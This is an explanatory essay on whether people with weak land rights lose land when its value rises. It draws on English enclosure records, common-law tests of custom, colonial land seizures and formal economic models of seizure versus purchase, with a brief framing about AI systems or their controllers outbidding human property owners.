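# Enclosure and land grabs: do weak holders lose land when its value rises?

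## Weak land rights and the claim about rising value

Enclosure turns land under shared or customary use into land from which one owner can exclude others. Around 1750 much of rural England was still unenclosed, and a cottager with a house, a garden and little else could keep a cow by grazing her on the village common. Writers of the time put the cow's worth at up to half a labourer's yearly wage. Tan (2002), in *'The Bull Is Half the Herd'*, gives a lower estimate. About one cow in three failed to calve in a given year and so gave no milk, and after allowing for this, a cow cleared about £2.48 a year, or nearly seven weeks' wages. Landlords got more rent from enclosed pasture. By Tan's figures, open land rented for about 9 shillings an acre around 1750 and enclosed land for about 25 shillings around 1800. The figures are fifty years apart, so enclosure may not account for the whole difference,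 but landowners certainly expected it to raise rents. Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, points out that this was why they enclosed, and that the conventional wisdom was that rents would double or treble.

Many writers hold that people in the cottager's position tend to lose their land, or the use of it, when such a gap opens, and that the risk grows as the gap widens. Most of the evidence comes from three episodes. In England, enclosure ran from about 1450 to 1850. Early enclosure was largely for sheep, while later enclosure was mostly carried out through acts of Parliament, which covered some 6.8 million acres, about a fifth of the country. In the European colonies, from the seventeenth century to the twentieth, settlers, companies and governments acquired most of the land of North America and Australia and much of southern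 Africa from its indigenous holders. Since 2000, investors have bought or leased tens of millions of hectares, mostly in poorer countries, in deals of 200 hectares or more.

Writers on AI discuss this history because they expect AI systems, or the people who control them, to find far more valuable uses for land and other property than most of its human owners can. They ask whether those owners would then keep their property, sell it at a good price, or lose it as cottagers did under enclosure.

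### Ownership, use and occupation

The cottager did not own the common. An owner in the modern sense can use land, keep others off it, and sell or let it. A use right is narrower and permits one activity on land that may belong to somebody else. Common rights are use rights that several people exercise over the same land, such as the right to graze animals, cut turf or gather fuel.

In the English village these rights overlapped. Hammond and Hammond (1911), in *The Village Labourer*, describe arable fields in which each farmer had scattered strips. A farmer could sell his strips, but the jury of the manor court decided what was grown on them, and his neighbours' animals grazed them after the harvest. The lord of the manor owned the uncultivated common, or "waste", in law, subject to the rights of the others. A statute of 1235 let him enclose part of the waste only if he left enough for his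 tenants. A Hoover Institution essay estimates that in 1750 the land in more than a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense.

The villagers had very different grounds for their claims. Freeholders owned their land outright. Copyholders held theirs by the custom of the manor, and an entry in the manor court's roll proved it. Cottagers had rights of common that went with the cottage they owned or rented. Squatters had built huts on the waste and cleared a little ground. In one part of the country, the rule was that a man could stay if he put up his cottage overnight and had smoke coming from the chimney by morning. This rule had no basis in statute. Such a squatter occupied the land without title, and his security depended on the tolerance of his neighbours and the lord.

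Customary tenure is the wider term for land rights that rest on a community's own rules and recognition, often without a registered title. It differs from open access, where anyone may use the land, because the community controls entry. Baker and Conning (2023), in *A Model of Enclosures*, list some of the ways communities do this: they restrict membership, regulate use, and require newcomers to pay or to prove themselves first. Families may hold particular plots, leave them to their children and rent them to other members, but they often cannot safely move away. A household that leaves for work in town may rent its plot to a neighbour who later refuses to pay or to move. Baker and Conning cite an estimate that 2.5 billion people who live off the land have insecure claims to it, because their country's law recognises those claims unclearly or protects them badly.

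### Rights that a court would not recognise

A village can follow a custom for centuries and still fail to prove it in court. Loux (1993), in *The Persistence of the Ancient Regime*, sets out the four tests that English common-law courts had settled on by the seventeenth century. The custom had to be ancient, which in theory meant that it went back to 1189, and it had to have been followed without interruption. It also had to be certain, applying to a definite place and a definite set of people, and reasonable, which the judge decided.

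The test of certainty did the most damage to poor villagers. The inhabitants of Stixwould in Lincolnshire had customarily grazed cattle on the waste. In Gateward's Case (1607) the Court of King's Bench held that "inhabitants" were too uncertain a body to have a right of common. The court reasoned that people moved in and out, so no identifiable person could ever give the right up, and each newcomer would acquire it afresh. Copyholders could claim such a right because it attached to their holdings. A cottager might also succeed by showing long use attached to a particular cottage, which the law took as proof of a forgotten grant. A family that merely lived in the village had neither basis for a claim. Loux thinks the judges mainly wanted to let landowners enclose, and the court's worry about rights that nobody could extinguish fits that reading.

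Something similar happened to gleaning, the gathering of grain left in the field after harvest. In 1788 the Court of Common Pleas ruled that nobody had a common-law right to glean, although gleaning was important to many labouring families, according to *Legal Change, Customary Right, and Social Conflict in Late Eighteenth-Century England*.

Loux quotes the historian E. P. Thompson, who observed that labourers did not take cases to the royal courts, and that their rights could be "lost silently and without contest" unless someone with a substantial interest was on their side. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, quotes the historian J. D. Chambers, who noted that labourers who used the commons by custom do not appear in enclosure awards or land tax returns because they had no proprietary rights. A count of the losers based on those documents will therefore miss many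 of the weakest.

Loux's main argument is that custom survived as a source of law in the nineteenth century, although Thompson believed that eighteenth-century judges had destroyed it. Nineteenth-century judges upheld the customs of copyholders and villagers' rights to hold markets and play games on private land. As late as 1904, the fishermen of Walmer, in Kent, stopped a landowner from building on the ground where they had always dried their nets. But as markets developed and materials such as gravel, brushwood and river trout acquired a price, disputes over them reached the courts, and judges held that villagers could not claim a customary right to take them merely as inhabitants.

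### The claim in four parts

A weak holder is a person or group whose claim to land has little backing from courts, votes, money or force compared with those who want the land. Under that definition, "weak holders lose land when its value rises" combines four statements, any of which could be false while the others are true.

1. The value of the land to a stronger party rises.
2. Transfers from weak holders to stronger parties then become more frequent.
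3. The holders receive less than the land is worth.
4. The loss is greater where the holders' bargaining power is smaller.

In the first statement, "value" means what the land would bring the stronger party, which may be far more than it earns in its present use. A higher price for wool or wheat, a new railway, or the discovery of a mineral can raise it. Enclosure also tends to raise rents, so finding that enclosed land is worth more than open land does not show that high value led to enclosure. To support the claim, the evidence has to show that value rose before enclosure, preferably from a cause outside the village.

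Testing the second statement requires a comparison with places where value did not rise. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2023) reports a related comparison, in which the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed open. This is fair evidence of how enclosure affected small owners, but it doesn't show whether rising prices prompted the enclosures, or whether the owners who disappeared sold at a loss or for a good price.

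The third statement can be tested against what the holder gives up or what the taker gains. Even by the lower standard, the holder's loss, compensation in England often fell short. Tan calculates that a commoner who gave up a cow needed about 6.4 acres of newly enclosed land, at the rent gains of the 1800s, to be no worse off. One who kept the cow still needed about 3.4 acres, because the common had come with the free use of a bull, and hiring one cost money and gave the cow fewer chances to conceive. Commoners who proved their rights often received two or three acres, but more commonly less than one.

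Bargaining power, in the fourth statement, is the ability to make a taker pay or stop, through law, votes, force, allies or being needed. It is hard to observe directly. Baker and Conning represent it by τ (tau), the share of the land's existing rent that an encloser has to pay to the people he displaces. At τ = 0 he pays nothing, and at τ = 1 he compensates them in full. This merges the third statement with the fourth, because low payment becomes the sign of weakness. An empirical test needs a separate measure of power, such as whether the holders could vote or had a document that a court would accept.

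### Dispossession, sale and efficient transfer

Suppose an acre of common land earns its users 9 shillings a year after labour and other costs, which is its land rent. Fencing it would raise the rent to 25 shillings but cost the equivalent of 6 shillings a year, leaving 19 shillings and making the country better off by 10. If the landlord offers the users 12 shillings a year and they freely accept, this is a sale and both sides gain. If he fences the acre and pays nothing, the country still gains 10 shillings, but he gains 19 and the users lose 9. Economists can call both transfers efficient because output rises by more than the cost. Only the second is dispossession, which means losing land or its use without free consent or without full payment.

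Now let the fenced acre yield only 13 shillings. After the cost of fencing 7 remain, which is less than the 9 that the common produced. A landlord who had to compensate the users would leave the acre alone. One who can ignore them gains 7 shillings by enclosing it, and the country loses 2. In Baker and Conning's notation an encloser goes ahead when

r<sub>e</sub> − τr<sub>c</sub> − c ≥ 0,

where r<sub>e</sub> is the rent of the enclosed land, r<sub>c</sub> the rent its users were getting and c the cost of enclosing. A low τ thus does two separate kinds of harm. It leaves the displaced uncompensated, and it makes some enclosures profitable that reduce total output.

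Owners could also be paid for their land without freely agreeing to give it up. Under parliamentary enclosure, the owners of three-quarters of a parish's land by value could proceed over the objections of the rest, according to *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. An objector who received a plot of equal worth had therefore been paid without agreeing. A small owner who sold up because he could not borrow enough to meet the expense of enclosure had agreed, at least on paper, but he would hardly have chosen to sell a year earlier.

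Historians still disagree about whether enclosure raised output. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, find that it raised crop yields. Allen, using farm records from the late 1760s, finds no gain in efficiency and a large shift of income from farmers to landowners. Either finding is compatible with the cottager losing his cow.

### The opposite expectation

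A respected body of theory predicts that land rights will become clearer and better protected as land rises in value. Its best-known source is the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1967 that people define property rights once the gains from doing so exceed the cost. Land of little value is rarely worth surveying or registering. When it becomes valuable, its holders have reason to mark boundaries, write down their rules and pay for a lawyer, and the state has reason to keep a register. Baker and Conning group Demsetz with writers who expect such changes to come from below, through local bargaining, and to tend towards efficiency.

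Some of the history fits the expectation that rights become clearer as land gains value. Loux notes that medieval villages had little need to define rights to turf and small wood, because land was plentiful and the products had no market value. On the American frontier, the Preemption Acts of the 1830s and 1840s recognised the claims of squatters who had settled and improved public land. But clearer rights for one person may mean none for another. The squatters gained security on land that Native nations had held before them, and Gateward's Case clarified who could graze the waste by excluding others. The two expectations conflict only over the people already on the land, so a test has to measure their security before and after the rise in value.

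The dispossession claim would be doubtful if land changed hands no more often where its value had jumped than where it had not, or if holders without votes or documents did as well from the transfers as holders with both. Regular payment at full value would refute the claim's third part even if transfers became more frequent. The theory of clearer rights would be doubtful if, after land rose in value, courts and registries regularly refused claims they had earlier tolerated, or registered the land in the name of a chief or an outside investor.

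In another explanation, rising value plays only a small part. The Marxist historians Robert Brenner and Ellen Wood, as Baker and Conning summarise them, trace English enclosure to a shift in class power that let landlords evict peasants whom custom had protected. In the notation above, τ fell, so enclosures that had never been worth the compensation became profitable at the old rents. If land is usually lost this way, losses should cluster around conquests and changes of law, whether or not prices rose beforehand.

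## Models of purchase and seizure

A weak holder can lose land because its value rises or because power shifts, and economists disagree about how the two combine. In Harold Demsetz's theory, people who share a resource divide it among themselves once it becomes valuable enough, whereas in Karl Marx's account landlords take it from them. In Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney's model, the stronger party decides whether to seize or buy land by comparing the cost of fighting with the cost of paying.

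### Users who divide their own land

Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, used overhunting as his main example. Where anyone may hunt, each animal a hunter kills leaves fewer for the rest, and he has no reason to spare breeding stock that somebody else will shoot. Economists call this an externality, an effect that the person causing it leaves out of his decision. A family with its own hunting ground will have less game later if it overhunts, so it hunts more carefully. But agreeing on boundaries and keeping out poachers takes effort, which Demsetz expected people to make once a new market or technique made it worthwhile.

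His evidence came from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, who had studied the Montagnais, Native hunters around Quebec. Jesuits who wrote about them in the 1630s and 1640s recorded nothing like private land. The fur trade then made beaver far more valuable, and hunting increased. By the early eighteenth century, bands were allotting themselves hunting grounds about two leagues square. An account of 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests to keep others off, and by mid-century the territories were fairly stable. A starving man could still kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail. Leacock found the oldest and most complete territories near the early centres of the trade. On the southwestern plains, where the animals had less commercial value and wandered over great distances, no such rights developed.

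In Demsetz's account, the Montagnais kept their land because the traders wanted furs and needed hunters to supply them, so nobody gained by removing the hunters. When Demsetz turned to farmland, he simply assumed that the existing members of the community would receive the new titles, and he let chance decide who got which plot. He was asking whether the land would be used well, and for that question it hardly matters who owns it first. He made the same point about slavery. If slaves may buy their freedom, their owner has to consider what freedom is worth to them, much as an employer of free workers has to consider their wages. Demsetz argued that both arrangements can lead to an efficient use of labour, although they distribute wealth differently, and a commoner facing enclosure would have cared mainly about the distribution.

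The legal scholar Daniel Fitzpatrick objected in *Evolution and Chaos in Property Rights Systems* (2006) that the benefits of property rights do not ensure that anyone can enforce them. He considered countries where state law and local custom both allocate land. One claimant may hold a government title, but the agencies behind it are too weak or too distrusted to keep villagers out. The villagers rely on custom, which may not keep out newcomers with other backers. As the land gains value, more people press their claims and nobody can exclude the rest. Fitzpatrick argued that rising values are then more likely to produce open access than private property, and he cited conflicts between farmers and herders in sub-Saharan Africa. Weak holders may keep using the land for years, but with less and less security.

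### Landlords who stop honouring custom

Marx's account of enclosure centres on the expulsion of the holders. In the last part of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he described how English landlords drove peasants from land they had held by custom. He called this "so-called primitive accumulation", because it supplied early capitalism with wealth to invest and landless workers. Cohen and Weitzman (1975) built a formal model to show that the argument was coherent.

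In their reading, a medieval lord wanted men more than money. Land brought him soldiers, loyalty and standing, and custom limited what he could demand from the peasants who worked it. Later landlords saw land mainly as a source of income. Enclosure gave them the legal right to replace customary dues with the highest rent they could get, and the peasants entered the labour market at a lower standard of living. Marx considered enclosure brutal but also progressive, because it led to a more efficient system of production.

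The workers lose because enclosure changes who receives the land's contribution to the harvest. On a common that anyone may use, the users share the whole product. Once the land has a private owner, they earn a wage and he keeps the rent. In 1974, Weitzman concluded that workers are always better off with free access, even though it is inefficient. Baker and Conning show that this conclusion depends on his assumption that enclosure leaves productivity unchanged. In their illustrative case, labour accounts for two-thirds of output, so complete enclosure without compensation must raise productivity by half before workers earn as much as they did on the common.

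A rise in prices has a less direct effect in Marx's account than in Demsetz's. Cohen and Weitzman quote a historian who observed that, as late as the eighteenth century, many old landed families valued their estates only once a generation and would not raise rents just because grain was expensive. Tenants of such a family had little to fear from a high grain price, though it could ruin them under an heir who wanted the full market rent.

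Other historians doubt that landlords changed so much. They argue that medieval lords pursued profit as keenly as nineteenth-century farmers, and that changes in relative prices explain the behaviour of both. Cohen and Weitzman concede that lords in the thirteenth and early fourteenth centuries tightened the management of their estates and tried to extract higher payments, but reply that even a greedy lord would have faced custom, inertia and peasant resistance. That is a reasonable answer, but it shifts the explanation from landlords' motives to the limits on their power.

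### Fighting or paying

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) applied this kind of reasoning to the United States and the Native nations whose land its settlers wanted. They asked why land disputes mostly ended in negotiation at first but increasingly led to war. They call taking land by force a raid and acquiring it for an agreed payment a trade.

Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, restate the model in three quantities. Each side has something to gain by fighting, a cost of fighting and a cost of negotiating. Its surplus from trade is

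cost of fighting − gain from fighting − cost of negotiating,

and a bargain is possible when the two sides' surpluses add up to more than zero. Suppose settlers could seize a valley worth 60 to them, but the fight would cost them 80 and negotiation only 5. Their surplus from trade is 15. Now let taxpayers elsewhere maintain an army that bears 50 of the 80. The settlers' own cost falls to 30, their surplus becomes −35, and they'll press for war. The war costs the country as much as before.

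Anderson and McChesney attributed the turn to war to a shift of this kind. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The standing army that dates from that war spread the cost of fighting over all taxpayers. It also created a body of professional soldiers who gained from war "even if fighting is a negative-sum act for the population as a whole" (quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*).

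Anderson and McChesney's counts of treaties and battles follow the pattern they expected. In every decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles, according to a summary in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. After the army expanded during the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased, and in 1871 Congress voted to ratify no more of them. Anderson and McChesney also estimated the army's effect statistically, allowing for population change and newly settled land. They found that the standing army of the Mexican War added almost 12 battles a year, and the build-up before and during the Civil War added about 25, according to FEE's *Why the Founding Fathers Feared a Standing Army* (2019).

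The timing only partly supports the argument. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, puts the end of the peaceful period at about 1830, well before the Mexican War. The army's growth and move west also depended partly on the demand for land. The Independent Institute's article, a polemic against federal policy, criticizes Anderson and McChesney for never asking why the army replaced the militias on the frontier in 1865. It argues that the army's task was to clear the way for the transcontinental railroads. If so, some of the battles that Anderson and McChesney attribute to cheap force were a response to the rising value of the land.

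A treaty is also weak evidence of a willing sale. Settlers who could take the valley at a cost of 30 had no reason to offer more than 30 for it, and a nation that knew this might sign. The number of treaties shows how often the parties avoided battle, but treaty prices could still reflect the threat of battle.

Candela and Geloso studied a place where settlers could not pass on the cost of fighting. Around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now Atlantic Canada, French settlers known as Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq. The area had good farmland, and the Acadians were richer than other French colonists. The two peoples lived in peace for more than a century, until the British deported most of the Acadians in 1755, although the theory that value alone attracts seizure predicts war. The Acadians had almost no government or army to call on, and a musket cost a substantial part of a year's income.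 Both peoples also made collective decisions by consensus, so a few men who wanted land could not easily commit everyone else to a war. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and they campaigned against the Mohawk. The contrast fits the argument that seizure depends on who pays for the fighting. But the Acadian case covers only one region, which Candela and Geloso chose because it was a striking exception.

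In this model, a higher land value raises the gain from fighting, so raids become more attractive unless the holders also become more willing to fight. Lopez Cruz and Torrens (2026) list a similar effect, in which international trade raises the value of a contested resource, among the main theories linking trade and war.

### The taker's rule, with numbers

Baker and Conning, in the February 2026 version of their model, bring these arguments together using four quantities.

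- θ (theta) is the productivity of enclosed land relative to unenclosed land, given the same labour. At θ = 1.2 enclosed land produces a fifth more, and at θ = 1 enclosure adds nothing.
- c is the cost of enclosing a plot and enforcing exclusive ownership of it.
- μ (mu) is the quality of customary governance, from 0 to 1. At 0 a household has to occupy its land to keep it. At 1 the community upholds the household's claim even when its members work elsewhere.
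- τ is, as before, the share of the customary rent that the taker has to pay. Anderson and McChesney's raid lies near 0 and their trade near 1.

The rule from the previous section was to enclose if r<sub>e</sub> − τr<sub>c</sub> − c ≥ 0, where r<sub>e</sub> is the enclosed rent and r<sub>c</sub> the customary rent. Suppose the same number of people work the plot whether or not someone encloses it. The customary rent is 10, the enclosed rent is 12, the cost of enclosing, c, is 5, and τ is 0.8. A taker would receive 12, pay the holders 8 and spend 5 on enclosing. He would lose 1, so he would not enclose the land.

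If a better market doubles both rents, the taker receives 24, pays the holders 16 and spends 5 on enclosure. He gains 3, so he takes the land. The holders get 16 instead of 20, a loss of 4. Society loses 1, because enclosure costs 5 and raises the land's rent by only 4.

| Customary and enclosed rent | τ | Taker's gain from enclosing | Holders' gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 0.8 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
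| 20 and 24 | 0.8 | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| 20 and 24 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 30 and 36 | 0.8 | +7 | −6 | +1 |
| 30 and 36 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

At τ = 0.8, the taker avoids paying a fifth of the customary rent, which can lead him to enclose too early. That fifth is worth 2 to him at the old rents and 4 after they double, while the cost of enclosing stays at 5. He starts to profit when rents reach 1.25 times their original level, but enclosure is worth its cost to society only at 2.5 times. Between those levels, he takes land that would have been better left alone. At τ = 1 the two thresholds coincide, and he does not take the land until enclosure is worth its cost.

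The example assumes that both rents rise together while the cost of enclosing stays the same. If fences, surveyors and lawyers also doubled in price, the taker's gain would go from −1 to −2 and the land would remain safe. The holders are in more danger if only the enclosed rent rises, because the land is then at risk once that rent passes 13, even though the customary rent is still 10. If only the customary rent rises, the holders are safer, because the taker owes more but earns no more from the land. That protection disappears at τ = 0, because the taker then pays nothing however valuable the customary use becomes.

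Even τ = 1 is a modest payment. Suppose a mineral discovery raises the enclosed rent to 100 while the customary rent stays at 10. The taker pays the holders 10, spends 5 and keeps 85. The holders are no worse off, but they get no share of the gain. Holders with the power to refuse might bargain for anything between 10 and 95. Baker and Conning cap τ at 1, so their model cannot represent a community that negotiates a royalty.

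Even when τ is high, the holders may receive nothing. In Baker and Conning's model, τ can represent legal compensation, informal bargaining power or the cost of overcoming resistance. These have the same effect on the taker's decision but leave the holders in very different positions. If, at the doubled rents, the taker spends his 16 on guards and lawsuits, he still gains 3, but the holders lose the full 20.

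### Tipping points

In the full model, people move to wherever they can earn most, so one encloser's profit depends on what the others do. Baker and Conning imagine an economy that grows only blueberries. Suppose a plot of common, with its usual workers, yields blueberries worth 27, and labour accounts for two-thirds of output. Suppose also that enclosure adds nothing to productivity and nobody pays compensation. Under their formulas, the first person to enclose a plot then earns a rent of only 4. He has to match what workers earn on the common, where they share the whole product, so he finds it profitable to employ fewer than a third of the usual number.

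The people an encloser turns away crowd onto the rest of the common, and everyone there earns less. Wages fall, so the next encloser pays less for labour and makes a larger profit. Once all the land is enclosed, each plot earns a rent of 9.

If enclosing a plot costs 6, nobody wants to go first, but everybody wants to join in once enough others have. The common may therefore survive intact or disappear entirely. To predict which will happen, Baker and Conning use the theory of global games, which analyses how people act when each is slightly unsure of the facts and therefore of what others will do. Here, a potential encloser treats every share of enclosure by others, from none to all, as equally likely. His expected rent is then about 5.7, less than the cost of 6, so the common survives.

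A rise of about 7 percent in the value of the crop, from 27 to 29 a plot, lifts the expected rent to 6.1. If enclosing still costs 6 a plot, all the land is now enclosed. Society has spent that 6 without getting a larger harvest than the common would have produced, and the workers' income falls from 29 a plot to just over 19. Baker and Conning call this kind of waste a "tragedy of enclosure", in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, which is the overuse of an open resource.

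Such a rush happens only if enclosure adds fairly little to productivity. When θ is above 1.5 in this example, an enclosed plot employs more people than it did as common land. Each enclosure then draws workers away from the common and raises wages, which makes the next enclosure less profitable. Enclosure proceeds gradually and may stop too early, since enclosers do not receive the workers' gains.

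If tipping points are common, they will be hard to detect. After the same small rise in prices, one district could lose all its common land while a similar district lost none. A study that looked for losses in proportion to prices would find only a weak relationship between the two.

### Why a well-run common can attract a taker

Better customary governance (a higher μ) protects a community in one respect, because a rush to enclose is then possible only at lower levels of θ. At μ = 1, a rush can happen only if enclosure brings no gain in productivity. But without compensation, better governance can also make the land more attractive to a taker.

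In the blueberry example with output at 27, the land contributes 9 to each plot's product and the workers contribute 18. On an ungoverned common, people collect their share of the 9 only while they stay and work there, so an encloser would have to pay 27 for a plot's usual workforce to replace what they give up by leaving. If the village secures every household's claim, its members can work elsewhere and still receive their share of the rent, so they are willing to work for 18. The first encloser can then hire the usual workforce for 18 and earn a rent of 9 instead of 4. After paying 6 to enclose, he gains 3, where on the ungoverned common he would have lost 2. His gain does not come from any improvement to the land, and he would not enclose it if he had to pay the villagers the customary rent of 9.

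There is some evidence that secure claims to land free people to work elsewhere. Baker and Conning cite a study of Mexico's land reforms in the 1990s, which gave households certificates that let them keep their land without farming it. Those households were 28 percent more likely to have a member who had migrated. This supports the part of the argument about labour, but it does not show that others then took the land.

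Baker and Conning change μ while holding τ fixed, which probably makes the danger look more general than it is. A village that can control entry and settle disputes usually has leaders, records and some practice in acting together, which also help it resist a taker or hire a lawyer. The danger is greatest for a community that runs its own affairs well but has no standing in the courts that matter. Many villages with customary tenure are in that position.

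If takers must instead pay full compensation but nobody regulates the common, holders keep their land but production is lower than it could be. People stay on crowded land to protect their claims, and some enclosures that would have raised total output do not happen. Making enclosure cheaper is risky when τ is low. Baker and Conning give the example of a government that reduces the cost of land titles before it has protected customary claims, so that outsiders can afford to register land they would previously have left alone. Barbed wire had a similar effect on the American frontier by making fencing cheaper.

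The effect on ordinary households also depends on who collects the rent under custom. Baker and Conning consider a version in which chiefs or customary landlords charge for access and keep the money. Households have then lost the rent before enclosure, which takes it from the chief instead. If the common was well regulated, even a small increase in productivity may raise households' wages. If the taker pays compensation, however, the rule does not determine whether the households or the chief receive it.

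### What a model cannot settle

These results follow from the models' assumptions. The two rents, the cost of enclosing and τ determine whether a taker will profit and who will lose. The results do not show which values applied in a particular parish or colony, and Baker and Conning acknowledge that their model "does not resolve these debates empirically". Allen's finding that English enclosure brought no gain in efficiency fits a θ close to 1, while the higher yields that Heldring and colleagues found fit a larger θ. Both findings could be right about different places, but the model would be equally compatible with either being wrong.

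A particular weakness is that τ can be chosen after the event. A historian can then explain every lost common by a low τ and every surviving one by a high τ, so neither outcome tests the model. A fair test needs evidence from before the transfer of what the users earned from the land, what similar enclosed land earned, how much enclosure cost, and how much power the users had.

It would also help to know who paid for the force. If Anderson and McChesney are right, seizures should become more common when someone other than the taker starts paying for the force.

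## English parish records: who held common rights and who lost them

Most evidence on who gained and who lost when an English village enclosed its land comes from four kinds of record. Manor courts made the village by-laws, which usually fixed a "stint", the number of animals each holder of a right could graze (Shaw-Taylor 2025, *Who had access to common land?*). A cottage with a common right typically had a stint of two cows and six to ten sheep, while a farmer might get one cow for every 30 acres he held in the open fields. Court records also name people the village jury fined for breaking the rules.

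Landowners who petitioned Parliament for an enclosure act had to list the owners in the parish, the value of each holding and whether its owner agreed. The award at the end of the process recorded who received each plot, usually with a map. Land tax returns list the owners and occupiers of taxed land, so a historian can follow a family through an enclosure. But neither the award nor the tax returns show labourers who used the common by custom alone.

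### The enclosure of Barton-upon-Humber

Barton-upon-Humber, in Lincolnshire, had three large open fields in which farmers owned scattered strips. It also had river meadows, a marsh, pastures for cows and horses, and common grazing on the wolds. The parish was enclosed between 1793 and 1796 (Russell 1960, *The Enclosures of Barton-upon-Humber 1793–1796*). According to Heldring and colleagues, the main promoters were the landowners Marmaduke Nelson Graburn and William Graburn, and George and Sarah Uppleby, who owned the tithes. Tithes, a charge of about a tenth of the parish's farm output, had once supported the church but by then usually belonged to private people.

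Promoters of an enclosure hired a lawyer to draft a bill and then held a public meeting. From 1774 they also had to fix a notice to the church door on three Sundays in late summer. Before then, as the Hammonds pointed out, a landowner did not have to tell his neighbours that he was asking Parliament to redistribute their land.

Each owner could consent to an enclosure bill, dissent or remain neutral, but people who used the common without owning property were not counted. Parliament weighted the owners' answers by the value of their land. It set no official threshold until 1836, although people generally understood that a bill needed three-quarters or four-fifths by value. If 64 people owned land worth £4,000 a year and four of them held £3,200 of it, those four alone could give a bill 80 percent support by value, though they were only 6 percent of the owners.

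A committee of MPs, usually from the area, then checked the bill against Parliament's standing orders, a long list of legal requirements. The House generally followed the committee's advice, and bills often failed because some detail did not comply with the orders. Villagers who opposed a bill had little influence over these MPs, because less than a tenth of the population could vote and about 85 percent of elections were uncontested.

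Once the act passed, a surveyor and usually three commissioners took over. The bill named the commissioners, so the promoters had in effect proposed the people who would judge the claims. The commissioners held meetings at which villagers tried to establish their rights, and questioned residents about who used the commons and for what. Objections to another person's claim might have to be in writing, as the commissioners for two Norfolk parishes required in *Watton and Carbrooke Enclosures 1803*. A villager could appeal to the county magistrates or to the Court of Chancery in London. Finally, the commissioners posted the award on the church door and had it read in public. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, this work took from June 1782 to August 1785.

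At Barton, the enclosure award abolished all the common land, laid out new roads and replaced the scattered strips with compact farms. Afterwards the Graburns and the Upplebys owned 63 percent of the parish. This figure alone doesn't show that they gained at their neighbours' expense, because both families had been large landowners beforehand and the Upplebys received some of their land in place of tithes.

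Landowners also had to pay for enclosure. Heldring and colleagues cite the historian Michael Turner's estimate that it cost at least £12 an acre on average. An owner of 20 acres would have owed about £240, almost five years' income from such a farm in the late eighteenth century, and he had to pay before the enclosed land earned him anything. If rent rose by 16 shillings an acre, the difference between Tan's figures for 1750 and 1800, spending £12 an acre would return nearly 7 percent a year. A landlord who could borrow at 5 percent would profit, but a farmer with no credit might have to sell. However, Tan puts the typical gain in the first decade of the nineteenth century at only about 8 shillings an acre, which would not have covered the landlord's interest.

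Fencing was a particular burden on small plots, which have more boundary per acre. A square field of 40 acres has 44 yards of boundary per acre, while a square field of 2.5 acres has 176.

The same enclosure could therefore hurt different villagers at different steps.

| Step | Small owner | Cottager with a legal common right | User by custom alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition and consent | A few large owners could outweigh him | Carried little weight as an owner and none as a tenant | Had no say |
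| Committee of MPs | Needed money or a friendly MP to press an objection | Faced the same difficulty | Could sign a counter-petition, which the House might not record |
| Claims | Had to prove his title | Had to prove the right; if he rented, his landlord received the compensation | Had no claim that a court would uphold |
| Award | Lost his grazing on the common in return for a compact plot | Often received too little land to keep a cow | Received nothing, or a share in a plot held for the poor |
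| Costs and fencing | Might have to sell in order to pay | Might owe more than he could raise | Owed nothing, but lost access once the fences went up |

### The householders of Burton Latimer

People who used commons by custom seldom left much trace, but those of Burton Latimer, in Northamptonshire, did. Before its enclosure in 1803, the parish had a common of nearly 800 acres known as the wold. Anyone who lived in the parish could use it, according to the local history site burtonlatimer.info, which adapts an account by the historian Jeanette Neeson. A resident named Thomas Daniels told the commissioners that every householder who could get a cow grazed it there. Householders could also put a cow on the stubble after the harvest for a few shillings. The churchwarden and the overseers of the poor claimed the grazing for the "poor inhabitants", along with the right to cut furze (gorse, used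 as fuel). Under Gateward's Case, inhabitants could not hold such a right of common, but the village had honoured it anyway.

Seventy-eight people signed a petition against the bill, and about two-thirds seem to have had no land. The House of Commons journal listed only the total land its opponents owned. It did not mention that 57 people with little or nothing beyond their common rights, and eight tenants, opposed the bill. Sir William Dolben, an MP and the lord of a neighbouring manor, asked for better compensation for the poor and free fencing for land owned by local charities. But the bill's promoters had already discussed his amendments with the committee's chairman, who was on their side, and the committee rejected all of the amendments.

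The commissioners replaced the wold with about 73 acres, less than a tenth of its area. Householders could not graze this land. It was to be rented out, and the rector and churchwardens would spend the rent on poor relief as they saw fit. A family that had kept a cow without asking anyone's permission now depended on the rector's approval for relief. Half of the charities' boards of trustees also sold some of their land to pay for the enclosure. Charity land and common together shrank from about 1,100 acres in January 1803 to about 250 in March.

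### Robbery and scrupulous procedure

Marx called parliamentary enclosure a form of robbery. The Hammonds largely agreed, because they saw a governing class of landowners using its own Parliament to redistribute the land. E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", but said it followed fair rules of property and law that property owners had themselves laid down.

Historians who studied the procedure closely thought better of it. W. E. Tate found that the commissioners worked conscientiously and with "almost an excessive regard for legality". G. E. Mingay also stressed that the process was legal. McDonagh and Daniels (2012) note in *Enclosure stories* that Mingay and J. D. Chambers challenged the Hammonds' bleak view and argued that enclosure had contributed to the growing wealth of the Victorian countryside. Heldring and colleagues report that most scholars now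 think there was little corruption, and they consider "robbery" the wrong word.

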